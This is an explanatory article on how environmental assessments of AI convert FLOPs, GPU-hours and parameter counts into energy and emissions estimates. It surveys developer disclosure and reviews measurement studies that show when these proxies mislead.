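# Proxy metrics in environmental assessments of AI: how FLOPs, GPU-hours and parameter counts are turned into energy estimates, and when they mislead

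## What an assessment needs to know and why it is seldom measured

An environmental assessment of an AI system estimates the resources the system uses and the pollution that results. It usually covers electricity, the greenhouse gases emitted to generate it, the water that cools the machines, and the materials and manufacturing behind the hardware. It may be done for training, the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, or for inference, the work of answering users' queries. Companies need these figures for their emissions reports, and researchers use them to compare models and forecast how much electricity data centres will need.

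Few developers publish measured energy use, so assessors rely on proxies, which are easily obtained quantities used in place of the missing measurements. The common ones are FLOPs (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computation needs), GPU-hours (one accelerator chip, usually a graphics processing unit or GPU, allocated for one hour) and parameter counts (how many learned numbers a model contains). None of these measures energy, so the assessor needs further figures to convert them to kilowatt-hours, and the estimate is only as accurate as those figures.

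### What the assessor is trying to find out

Assessments usually start with electricity because it causes most of the emissions. Operating electricity has historically accounted for over 90% of a data centre's lifetime emissions, according to Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*. The rest is mostly embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and buildings, and its share grows as grids get cleaner. For Google's own AI chips, Newkirk and colleagues cite a life-cycle study that put the operating share at 90%, or 70% after counting purchases of zero-carbon power. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a measurement-based study of building a language model, embodied emissions are also the least understood part of the total and will remain so until chip makers publish manufacturing data.

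Water use is even harder to estimate. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026), a proposed accounting method led by the climate-software firm Watershed, separates the water that data centres use on site from the water that power plants use. It also separates withdrawal, where most of the water returns to its source, from consumption, where it evaporates. Two gas plants with nearly the same emissions per kilowatt-hour can differ widely in water use if their cooling systems differ. A water estimate derived from electricity use therefore has a wider error than the matching emissions estimate.

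Careful assessors can also disagree because they use different measurement boundaries, meaning that their figures include different things. An inference figure might cover only the chips, or also the servers around them, the machines on standby for busy hours, and the cooling. A training figure might cover only the final run, or also the failed runs and experiments that led up to it. Bistline and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which final runs made up a minority of developers' research computing, so an assessment of the final run alone can leave out more than half of the computing.

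### Power, energy, operations and speed

A chip's power, in watts, is the rate at which it uses electricity, and its energy use, in watt-hours, is the total over time. Liu, Liu and Hu (2025), in *Metrics and evaluations for computational and sustainable AI efficiency*, write the relation as E = ∫P dt, which in practice means taking power readings throughout the job and summing them over time. If the power is steady, energy is power multiplied by time, so 700 watts for one hour is 0.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Without readings, assessors often use rated power, the maximum sustained power that the manufacturer states for a chip or server, often called thermal design power (TDP). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at 700 watts, but a chip may draw much less than its rated power for most of a job.

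FLOPs, a count of floating-point operations, are easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of those operations a chip performs per second. A chip that sustains 300 trillion FLOP/s for one hour performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Real jobs rarely reach the peak speed that manufacturers advertise, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a job achieves.

An assessor needs two more ratios to convert the chips' electricity use into emissions. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 20% to the computing equipment's consumption. Carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and depends on the mix of power plants supplying the site.

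### The chain of estimation

Put in order, these quantities form a chain. Here is a small invented job, with round numbers throughout.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 1.08 × 10²¹ FLOPs ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s peak × 30% utilisation), in hours | 1,000 GPU-hours |
| Chip energy | 1,000 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW per chip | 700 kWh |
| Facility energy | 700 kWh × PUE of 1.2 | 840 kWh |
| Emissions | 840 kWh × 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh | 336 kg |

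An assessor who knows the GPU-hours can enter at the second row and skip the operation count. (A fuller version adds the servers around the chips before applying the PUE, since PUE is a ratio to all the computing equipment.)

Each factor can be wrong independently of the others. If the chips average 0.5 kW, the estimate falls to 240 kg. With a PUE of 1.56, which Bistline and colleagues take as the worldwide average, it rises to 437 kg. With 0.282 kg per kWh, their figure for a grid in the eastern United States, it is 237 kg. If utilisation was 15% rather than 30%, the job took twice as many GPU-hours and the estimate doubles. The assessor can't detect these errors from the result alone, because a wrong factor produces a number that looks as plausible as a correct one.

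Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, apply the same chain to thousands of open models and combine the errors with the standard rule for products:

ΔE/E ≈ √( Σ (Δxᵢ/xᵢ)² )

where each xᵢ is one factor. Three factors, each uncertain by 20%, give a combined uncertainty of about 35%. The rule holds for small errors that have nothing to do with each other. If all three factors are 20% too high, the result is 73% too high, and that is exactly what happens when an assessor picks a cautious, high value at every step.

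In Wang and colleagues' version of the chain, utilisation cancels out, because low utilisation lengthens the job but lowers the chip's power in the same proportion. Under that formula, a chip at half speed takes twice as long at half the power and uses the same energy. Real chips keep drawing power while they wait for data, so low utilisation increases energy use. Wang and colleagues allow for some of this loss with a separate factor for restarts, communication and delays.

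Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with the published emissions of 292 models, after dropping unreliable disclosures and trimming the extremes. The median error was 32%, and 74% of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the published figures. This is encouraging, but the test is weaker than it looks because many published figures are also calculated from proxies. Newkirk and colleagues note that Meta, for example, multiplies GPU-hours by the chip's rated power for its Llama models. The estimate of 412 tonnes for the Llama 2 family is close to Meta's 384, but this only shows that two proxy calculations agree.

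The same calculation can be run backwards to check published figures. Bistline and colleagues quote 11,390 tonnes of emissions and 7.0 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.3. At 0.7 kW per GPU, those GPU-hours come to 4.9 million kWh, so the carbon intensity would have to be 2.3 kg per kWh, almost seven times the US average of 0.341 that the same paper uses. The two figures therefore cannot refer to the same job. Most likely, the tonnage covers the whole Llama 3 family and the GPU-hours cover a single model. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports the tonnage for the whole family.

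### Why measurements are missing

Readings from a power meter would replace the first two rows of the table. Data centres have many meters, but the readings rarely reach assessors, for several unrelated reasons.

The most obvious reason these figures are missing is commercial secrecy. Energy per query, batch sizes (how many requests a chip handles at once) and hardware utilisation together reveal how cheaply a company can serve its model, and Bistline and colleagues accept that developers have a legitimate interest in protecting them. Newkirk and colleagues add that as training has become more expensive, running the machines efficiently has become a competitive advantage, and public information has become scarce. Luccioni and colleagues are unconvinced, pointing out that food companies print ingredients and drug makers list side effects, and both industries remain competitive. Bistline and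 colleagues argue that disclosure could serve developers' own interests, because outside benchmarks tend to overstate the energy use of large commercial services, and a developer that stays silent may be leaving an inflated figure in circulation. Neither argument has persuaded many developers so far.

The developer often does not have the reading either. A company that trains on rented machines has to get energy data from its cloud provider, and the contract may forbid the company to share the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies led from Stanford, lets a developer earn the point for energy disclosure by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the party that holds it.

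Customers who only use a model have even less information. Those who call it through the developer's own programming interface can usually see how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model read and wrote, but learn little about where the computation happened. Customers who use it through a cloud company can see the region. Users of chat apps and coding assistants often see neither token counts nor location. Amazon and Microsoft give cloud customers emissions dashboards, but as of mid-2026 neither listed its hosted AI models separately, according to Bistline and colleagues. Only customers that run an open model on their own machines can measure whatever they like.

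Even a provider that meters every machine has to work out how much of the energy to attribute to the model being assessed. One data centre may serve thousands of users and many models at once and keep spare machines running for peak hours. The estimate for any one model depends on the rule used to divide the total.

Other assessments lack measurements because they are made too late or too early. Newkirk and colleagues observe that power readings typically can't be retrieved months or years after a training run. Software such as CodeCarbon can log energy use, but only while the run is in progress. When an assessment is made before a system exists, for a planning application or a purchasing decision, there is nothing to measure, and proxies are the only option however open the developer is. The EU's AI Act lets developers estimate a model's energy use from computing resources where they have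 no measurement.

### What developers disclose

Luccioni and colleagues classified 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025 by what their developers disclosed about their environmental footprint. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy or emissions, and as indirect if it released the model or its training compute, which let others make an estimate. From 2010 to 2018, no developer disclosed directly, and 17% of models allowed an indirect estimate. Direct disclosure peaked at 10% of models in 2022, then fell as models became commercial products. By the first quarter of 2025, developers disclosed nothing about most new models. The 10% overstates how many developers measured their energy use, because the direct category included figures calculated from rated power.

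Disclosure is even rarer when models are weighted by use. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, went to models with no disclosure, and 2% went to a model with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's traffic is not representative of all AI use, but the big chat apps it leaves out also run mostly on closed models.

Later surveys show little change. The Stanford index of December 2025 has separate indicators for the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of a model's final training run. It scored 13 companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* lists ten that disclosed none of the key environmental information about building their models: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.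 Google is on the list despite having published a measured energy figure for a typical query to its Gemini assistant, because the indicators concern training.

The most recent check of what a public body can find out about a model before choosing it comes from Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing company. In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) took 21 questions based on the EU's documentation form for AI developers and looked for public answers about 39 models between March and May 2026. Compute and energy scored lowest of the seven subject areas, at 11.5% of the possible points. Developers disclosed no training energy for 33 of the 39 models and gave no measurement method for 31. Developers that had signed the EU's code of practice did only marginally better overall, and they were ahead on subjects such as intended use, not energy.

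Open models seldom come with footprint figures either. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, has had a field for emissions since 2022, but Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 0.2% of its more than two million model pages give any footprint. That percentage understates how often developers report, because many pages are copies or conversions that involved no new training. Many of the figures that do exist are inconsistent or clearly wrong.

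When measurements are missing, people repeat poorly sourced estimates. The best-known is that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The chairman was talking about money and had no access to OpenAI's data. A later estimate combined the remark with Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search. That figure dates from 2009, and the search engine has changed since then. Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use that Luccioni and colleagues examined in April 2025, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison, and five called for caution.

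Researchers have responded by building better proxies. In September 2026, a new organisation, Sustainable AI Group, launched its *CLEER Dashboard* (Heatmap News, *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?*, 2026). The dashboard estimates the energy per token of closed models by matching each one to open models of similar observed performance whose energy the group has measured. The group needed more than 2,400 test runs to estimate a quantity that the developers could in principle look up.

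### Where the three proxies came from

FLOPs, GPU-hours and parameter counts were all created for purposes other than estimating a data centre's electricity use, and those purposes explain much about how they fail as energy proxies.

The use of FLOPs in these assessments comes from *Green AI*, a 2019 position paper by Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI. They were worried by a 300,000-fold rise in training compute between 2012 and 2018, and by a research culture that rewarded accuracy regardless of the compute used. In their sample of 60 conference papers, a large majority aimed at accuracy and few at efficiency. They wanted every paper to report how much computation its result had taken, which they argued was proportional to the computation needed to process one example, the size of the training data, and the number of tuning experiments.

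Schwartz and colleagues chose to measure work by counting operations, after rejecting carbon emissions, electricity use, running time and parameter counts. Carbon emissions depend on the local grid, so two labs that run the same job would report different numbers. Electricity use depends on the hardware, and running time depends on both the hardware and whatever else the machine is doing. Parameter counts avoid these problems, but two models of the same size can do different amounts of work, for instance when one is deeper and the other wider. A count of operations depends only on the model, so it is the same in every lab. They called it FPO because "FLOPs" already had more than one meaning. They acknowledged that it leaves out the energy used by memory and that two implementations of one model can need very different amounts of work.

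"Green AI" recommended FLOPs in 2019 as a fair way to compare models because the count does not depend on hardware. That independence makes FLOPs a poor guide for an environmental assessment, which has to establish what a particular job used on particular machines in a particular place.

Newkirk and colleagues explain that cloud companies typically bill customers for training by the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, and that this product, GPU-hours, became industry shorthand for the scale of a model. Because the figure comes from billing, it often survives when the power readings do not, but it measures how long chips were allocated rather than how heavily they were used. An hour a chip spent waiting for data counts the same as an hour at full load.

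Parameter counts come from developers' model announcements. In 2019 Schwartz and colleagues listed roughly 350 million for Google's BERT-large and 1.5 billion for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Many open models still include the number in their names, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion. Developers of closed models have mostly stopped disclosing it, a change that Luccioni and colleagues connect with the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Dalerci and colleagues estimated energy per query for 39 models with EcoLogits, a tool that uses the number of output tokens, the total parameters and the active parameters, meaning the part of the model that processes any one token. For the closed models, they had to use the tool's guesses at the parameter counts.

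## Estimating energy from an operation count

An assessor who knows a model's design and how much data it processed can count its operations without access to the machines that ran it. Dividing the count by a chip's rated efficiency gives an energy estimate. If the developer has published the inputs, the count is usually accurate to within about ten per cent. The energy estimate is much less accurate. In a test on 1,200 image classifiers, it was on average about a third of the energy the chips used.

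### Counting the operations

A neural network is mostly a set of large tables of numbers, its parameters, by which it multiplies its input. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition: the chip multiplies an input value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. A layer that turns 1,000 input values into 1,000 output values has a million parameters and needs two million FLOPs. A language model runs its whole network once for each token, so for a model with N parameters

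FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × N

Engineers call one such run a forward pass, and answering a query takes nothing else. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Together they cost about 6N per token, so for D training tokens

Training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines to help developers work out which AI Act duties apply to them. In one example, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

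The formula can overestimate or underestimate the operation count. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of AI models, works through the first transformer, the 2017 design from which nearly all language models descend. That model has 213 million parameters, so the formula gives about 430 million FLOPs per token. The full count is 310 million, because 62 million of the parameters are in tables that convert words into numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. In models with many billions of parameters, these tables are a small share of the total.

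For long texts, the shortcut instead gives too low a count. In the attention step, a transformer relates each token to the others in the text, and 2N leaves out the part of this work that grows with the text's length. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, checked the effect on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. The Centre recommends the detailed formula for training that happens mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

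Parameter counts are an unreliable guide to operation counts for convolutional networks, long the standard design for images. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a larger image requires more operations but no more parameters. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, found a correlation of 0.994 between parameters and FLOPs for transformers but 0.772 for convolutional networks, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. For image models, assessors therefore take the operation count from the published paper or from software that adds up the operations layer by layer.

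In a mixture-of-experts model, N must count only the active parameters, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. The model card for Llama 4 Scout, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), lists 17 billion active parameters out of 109 billion. Llama 4 Maverick also has 17 billion active parameters, but 400 billion in total. Using the totals would overstate the computation per token 6.4 times for Scout and 23.5 times for Maverick. The idle parameters still affect energy use indirectly. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that all of Maverick's parameters stay in memory while it runs, so the total determines how many chips a provider must keep switched on to serve the model.

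A more common mistake is to treat a count of paired operations as a count of single ones. A multiplication and the addition that follows it nearly always come together, so some papers and software count the pair as one operation, a multiply-accumulate or MAC, and some of them still label the result FLOPs. Chip makers count both operations when they state a peak speed, so dividing a count of pairs by that speed gives half the right answer. The 2017 paper on MobileNet, a small network for phones, gives 569 million multiply-adds, and Desislavov and colleagues list the same network at 1.14 billion FLOPs. Epoch AI also doubles counts of pairs before entering them in its database. For a language model, if the published figure per token is close to the number of active parameters, rather than twice that number, it is a count of pairs.

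### Estimating compute that a developer has not disclosed

The count needs the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and developers of closed models usually publish neither. Forecasters who track the growth of AI have a second method that needs neither figure. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* traces both methods to a 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI. The second one is

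Training FLOPs ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI's ImageGPT, for example, took about 2,500 GPU-days to train on Nvidia V100s, each with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates that training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

The weak point is utilisation, which developers seldom report. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who set out both formulas in 2022, were unsure of the best value but recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and the Joint Research Centre gives 20–60% for language models. The Commission uses 50% in its examples and asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%. Assuming 50% utilisation when the true value was 30% makes the estimate two-thirds too high, which is outside that limit.

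Where developers have published enough data to use both methods, the results are fairly close. The Joint Research Centre compared them on 23 models from Epoch AI's database and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. It suggests reporting both figures and taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would typically be within about 20% of either figure.

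Epoch AI and the Joint Research Centre prefer different methods because they want the figure for different purposes. Epoch AI counts operations whenever it can, since that avoids guessing the chips' utilisation. The Joint Research Centre recommends the chip-time method for regulators because it is simple, covers all the work the chips did, and lets developers keep their designs and data sizes private. For an energy assessment, the chip-time method is mostly unnecessary, because an assessor can estimate energy directly from chip-hours without first calculating an operation count.

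If neither method is possible, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the results of models with known training compute, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. This overestimates compute for developers with unusually efficient training methods, so Epoch AI compares models with others of similar efficiency where it can.

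Epoch AI labels each entry in its database with a confidence level, which it treats as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Its entry for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration. Any energy estimate based on such an entry is at least as uncertain as the entry.

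Published compute figures can also leave out work that an environmental assessment should count because it uses electricity. The Commission wants to know how much compute contributed to a model's abilities, so it lets developers exclude evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments in generating training data. They may also exclude recomputation, in which a chip discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. A figure calculated for the AI Act is therefore likely to be lower than the number of operations the developer's chips performed, even if the developer followed the rules.

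The standard formula can also leave out computation. Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and for some of the training data it ran Behemoth only to produce outputs for Maverick to imitate. A forward pass through Behemoth's 288 billion active parameters takes 576 billion FLOPs per token. Training Maverick on the same token takes 102 billion, so the formula would omit most of the computation for that data.

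### Turning operations into kilowatt-hours

To convert a count into energy, the assessor needs to know how many operations a chip performs per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's speed divided by its power gives exactly that:

energy = FLOPs ÷ (FLOP/s per watt)

Assessors usually take a chip's peak speed and rated power from the manufacturer's data sheet. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and a rated power of 700 watts, which gives 1.41 trillion FLOPs per joule. Desislavov and colleagues used the ratio of peak speed to rated power to estimate how the energy use of AI models had changed over a decade. They noted that real efficiency varies with the workload, but thought the ratio accurate enough to show trends.

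Llama 4 Scout makes a good worked example because Meta has published both its active parameters and its training tokens, about 40 trillion.

1. Training compute: 6 × 17 × 10⁹ × 40 × 10¹² = 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.
2. Chip time at peak speed: one H100 performs at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. The run would therefore take 1.15 million GPU-hours.
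3. Energy at rated power: 1.15 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW = about 800,000 kWh, or 0.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

This is the energy that a perfectly efficient run in FP16 would have used in the chips alone. Meta's model card gives 5.0 million GPU-hours, more than four times the figure in step 2. The result also depends on which speed the assessor picks, and several choices are defensible:

| Speed assumed per H100 | GPU-hours | Chip energy at 700 W |
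|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP8, about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s | 0.57 million | 0.4 GWh |
| Peak in FP16, 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1.15 million | 0.8 GWh |
| 390 trillion FLOP/s, which Meta reached in training Behemoth | 2.9 million | 2.0 GWh |
| 30% of the FP16 peak | 3.8 million | 2.7 GWh |

The highest energy figure is almost seven times the lowest, although all four rows use the same model, number of tokens and chip. The table includes an FP8 row because Meta used that format for Behemoth.

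Some published conversion rates hold only under ideal conditions, though this is not obvious. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), which proposes a reporting routine for researchers who use AI in education, converts at about 2 trillion FLOPs per joule for an H100 in a data centre with a PUE of 1.5. In FP16, the peak rate on the chip's data sheet works out to only 0.94 trillion after that overhead. Reaching the higher rate requires running the chip at peak speed in FP8. The paper's results are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates, which is how it presents them.

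If a training-compute figure in a database was calculated from chip time, it already includes a utilisation rate, and dividing it by the chip's peak efficiency underestimates the energy used. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 H100-hours, which use about 259,000 kWh at rated power. The Commission converts those hours to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs at 50% utilisation. Dividing that count by the H100's peak efficiency of 1.41 trillion FLOPs per joule gives 128,000 kWh, about half the energy at rated power. To correct the estimate, the assessor has to divide it by the same utilisation rate that was used to calculate the FLOP count.

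### Why the formula underestimates

A chip reaches its peak speed only if it always has numbers ready to multiply. In practice it often waits for them to arrive from memory, and it draws power while it waits.

The effect is largest when a language model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time. For every new token, the chip must read all the active parameters from memory. In FP16 each parameter takes up two bytes and is used for two FLOPs, so the chip performs one FLOP per byte read. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so when it serves a single user it can do at most about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or a third of one per cent of its peak speed.

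Batching helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for many users. With 64 users, the same read supports 64 tokens, and the maximum speed rises accordingly. Power rises much less than output, so the energy per token falls. The improvement stops when the stored context for each conversation fills the chip's memory.

For the same reason, tokens that need the same number of FLOPs can use different amounts of energy. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates output tokens one at a time, so an output token usually uses more energy than an input token even though both take about 2N operations. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) proposes a more detailed formula for H100-class chips that treats the two stages separately and divides the energy into arithmetic, access to the parameters, and writing and reading the stored context. The result is still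 an estimate, and the formula needs calibration against measurements.

Training runs closer to peak speed because it processes large batches, but it also falls well short. The Joint Research Centre attributes this to limits on how fast chips can move data through memory and to calculations that have to wait for the results of others. Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip for Behemoth as a sign of high utilisation. That is 39% of the H100's FP16 peak, or about 20% of the peak for FP8, the format Meta was using.

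A common correction is to divide the estimate by an assumed utilisation. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026), a study of whether shorter prompts save energy, calculates energy per FLOP as rated power divided by the product of peak speed and utilisation, and gives 0.3–0.6 as the typical utilisation for inference. This makes the estimate more realistic, but it assumes that the chip always draws its full rated power, which overstates the power used by a chip that spends much of its time waiting. The paper notes that inference is often limited by memory, particularly when the chip handles one query at a time, and adjusts its formula so that energy rises less than proportionally with model size.

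The number format causes a different kind of error because it changes the energy used but not the operation count. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally whatever the format, and Epoch AI does the same. That is sensible for comparing the scale of training runs. Energy estimates usually account for the format by using the chip's peak speed in that format. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed at the same rated power, so the formula gives roughly half the energy.

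Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured 86 downloadable language-model versions on six kinds of hardware. FP8 versions used about a quarter less GPU energy than their FP16 counterparts, which is about half the saving the formula predicts. Benchmark scores did not measurably change.

More radical formats make a plain operation count almost meaningless for estimating energy. The Joint Research Centre describes an experimental design called BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations and reportedly cuts their energy use by a factor of 8.8 to 38.8. It calculates that the 6 in the training formula would have to fall to as little as 0.16 to reflect the saving. The adjusted result is an energy estimate rather than an operation count, and it depends on assumptions about how much energy the operations use.

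### What measurements show

Researchers have disputed the value of FLOPs as an energy proxy almost since Schwartz and colleagues promoted the count in 2019. In 2020, Henderson and colleagues measured more than 20 image models and found no strong correlation between energy and either FLOPs or parameters. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues argued in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that FLOPs, parameter counts and speed can rank the same models differently, so a paper that reports only one of them may mislead. That same year, Desislavov and colleagues still estimated energy from FLOPs and the rated efficiency of hardware.

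In *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024) ran the largest test of both positions for image models, measuring the energy use of 1,200 classifiers on two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100. They increased each model's batch size until the chip's memory was full, then compared the models at their most efficient batch sizes. On the A100, energy per image had a correlation of 0.87 with FLOPs, 0.66 with parameters and 0.90 with activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates and has to store.

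Yang and colleagues think that Henderson and colleagues missed the relationship because they processed one image at a time. A modern chip is mostly idle under such a load, which makes large models look better than they should. Henderson and colleagues also did not name the chip they used. The criticism is convincing, but many real services run chips at low load, and the earlier result may be more relevant to them.

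Yang and colleagues then tested the formula that Desislavov and colleagues had used. It underestimated energy by a factor of about 3.1 on average (geometric mean) and nearly 40 in the worst case. All the models drew close to the chip's rated power at their best batch size, so the error must come mainly from the speed the formula assumed, which was about three times what a typical model reached. Multiplying estimates by three would correct for the average, but the estimate for a model like the worst one would still be more than ten times too low.

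So a high correlation can go together with a large error in the estimate itself. The 0.87 shows that models with more FLOPs tend to use more energy, but it would be the same if the formula's estimates were three times too low for every model. The correlation is also high partly because the models' energy use spanned about four orders of magnitude. Software alone added a good deal of scatter. When Yang and colleagues ran the same models on the same A100 with two different software packages, the two sets of energy measurements had a correlation of 0.86, about the same as between energy and FLOPs.

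The formula does far worse on language models. Yang and Armour report roughly 3 joules per generated token for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters, on a server with eight H100s. The formula gives 0.03 joules for 44 billion FLOPs in FP16, a hundredth of the measured figure. Part of the gap is the energy for reading the prompts, which the measurement includes, but most of it probably comes from the waiting described above. Across their sample, the number of active parameters was a poor guide to the energy of a benchmark answer, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 depending on the hardware, where 1 would mean that both quantities put the models in the same order. Models also differ in how many tokens they write, which the parameter count doesn't measure.

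Nguyen and Pan (2026), in *CARB*, tested 13,419 configurations of a common type of convolutional network on two consumer graphics cards. They varied the network's depth and width, the image size, the batch size and the number format. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, the correlation with energy was 0.91 for FLOPs and 0.32 for parameter count.

The energy per FLOP still varied widely. Switching from FP32 to FP16 changed it by a factor of up to 1.37 for the same network, though typically by about 1.1. Increasing the batch size from 1–4 images to 17–64 had a larger effect, cutting the energy per FLOP by a factor of 5.9, after which it levelled off. These ratios are more useful than the absolute values. Dividing the paper's energy readings by its running times gives thousands of watts for a single card, so the readings must cover a whole loop of 100 runs, and its joules per FLOP are unsuitable as a conversion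 factor.

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) trained small copies of GraphCodeBERT, a model of programming languages, to imitate the original. They measured the copies' energy use on two tasks, repeating each measurement 20 times. Energy use rose significantly with FLOPs when the copies predicted security flaws (p = 6.5 × 10⁻⁷), but they found no significant relation when the copies detected duplicated code (p = 0.17 in the paper's text and 0.16 in its table). One copy with 0.20 billion FLOPs used about 8,000 joules on the test set, while another with 2.4 billion used about 4,400.

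The likely reason is how the copies differed. All the copies for duplicate detection had a single layer, so extra FLOPs meant more parallel work, which a powerful graphics card can do in little extra time when the model is only a few megabytes. The copies for predicting flaws varied in depth, and layers have to run one after another, so more FLOPs meant more time. The result may therefore not hold for models large enough to keep a chip busy.

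Barba Roque and colleagues also tried choosing the copies by predicted energy instead of by FLOPs. On duplicate detection, the median energy fell by a third, from 5,356 to 3,605 joules, even though the new copies needed more FLOPs. On flaw prediction, where choosing by FLOPs already worked, the change made no significant difference.

Two studies looked at training. del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *How to use model architecture and training environment*, trained image classifiers on a data-centre system and two ordinary computers, and rejected FLOPs as a good proxy for energy. Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, were more favourable to FLOPs. They trained seven networks on the same 10,000 images for the same number of rounds on two Nvidia P100 chips, and found a correlation of 0.85 between FLOPs and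 energy. With only seven networks and one run each, that correlation is uncertain, and the individual results are more informative. The last column of the table divides each network's energy by its FLOPs and sets the most efficient network to 1.

| Network | Billion FLOPs per image | Training energy (kWh) | Energy per FLOP, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.113 | 0.137 | 13.5 |
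| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.433 | 0.287 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.772 | 0.457 | 6.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.139 | 0.611 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.727 | 0.833 | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 8.911 | 2.579 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.701 | 3.026 | 1 |

ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/32 need almost the same number of FLOPs, yet ConvNeXt-Tiny used 3.1 times as much energy. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to its large filters, which need a lot of data from memory for each calculation. The ViT networks are transformers, which mostly multiply large matrices, and Nvidia's chips and software do that very efficiently. ConvNeXt-Tiny also ran for longer on the two chips than ViT-B/16 did, at a lower average power (about 240 watts for the pair against 330), so the chips were probably waiting for data.

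The smallest networks use the most energy per FLOP for a similar reason. MobileNetV3-Small drew only about 130 watts from the two chips together, which suggests that they were underused for much of the run. The largest network in the table requires almost 300 times as many FLOPs as the smallest but uses only 22 times as much energy.

### Ranking models by FLOPs

Many researchers think FLOPs can rank models by energy use within one family of designs but not across families. There is good evidence that they can do so within a family. In the table above, the two ViT networks use nearly the same energy per FLOP, and so do the two EfficientNets. Yang and colleagues found that a network's energy use rose almost in proportion to the size of its input images, as the FLOP count would predict. Networks in one family perform the same kinds of calculation, so memory access slows them in similar ways,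 and the errors in their FLOP-based estimates largely cancel out when they are compared.

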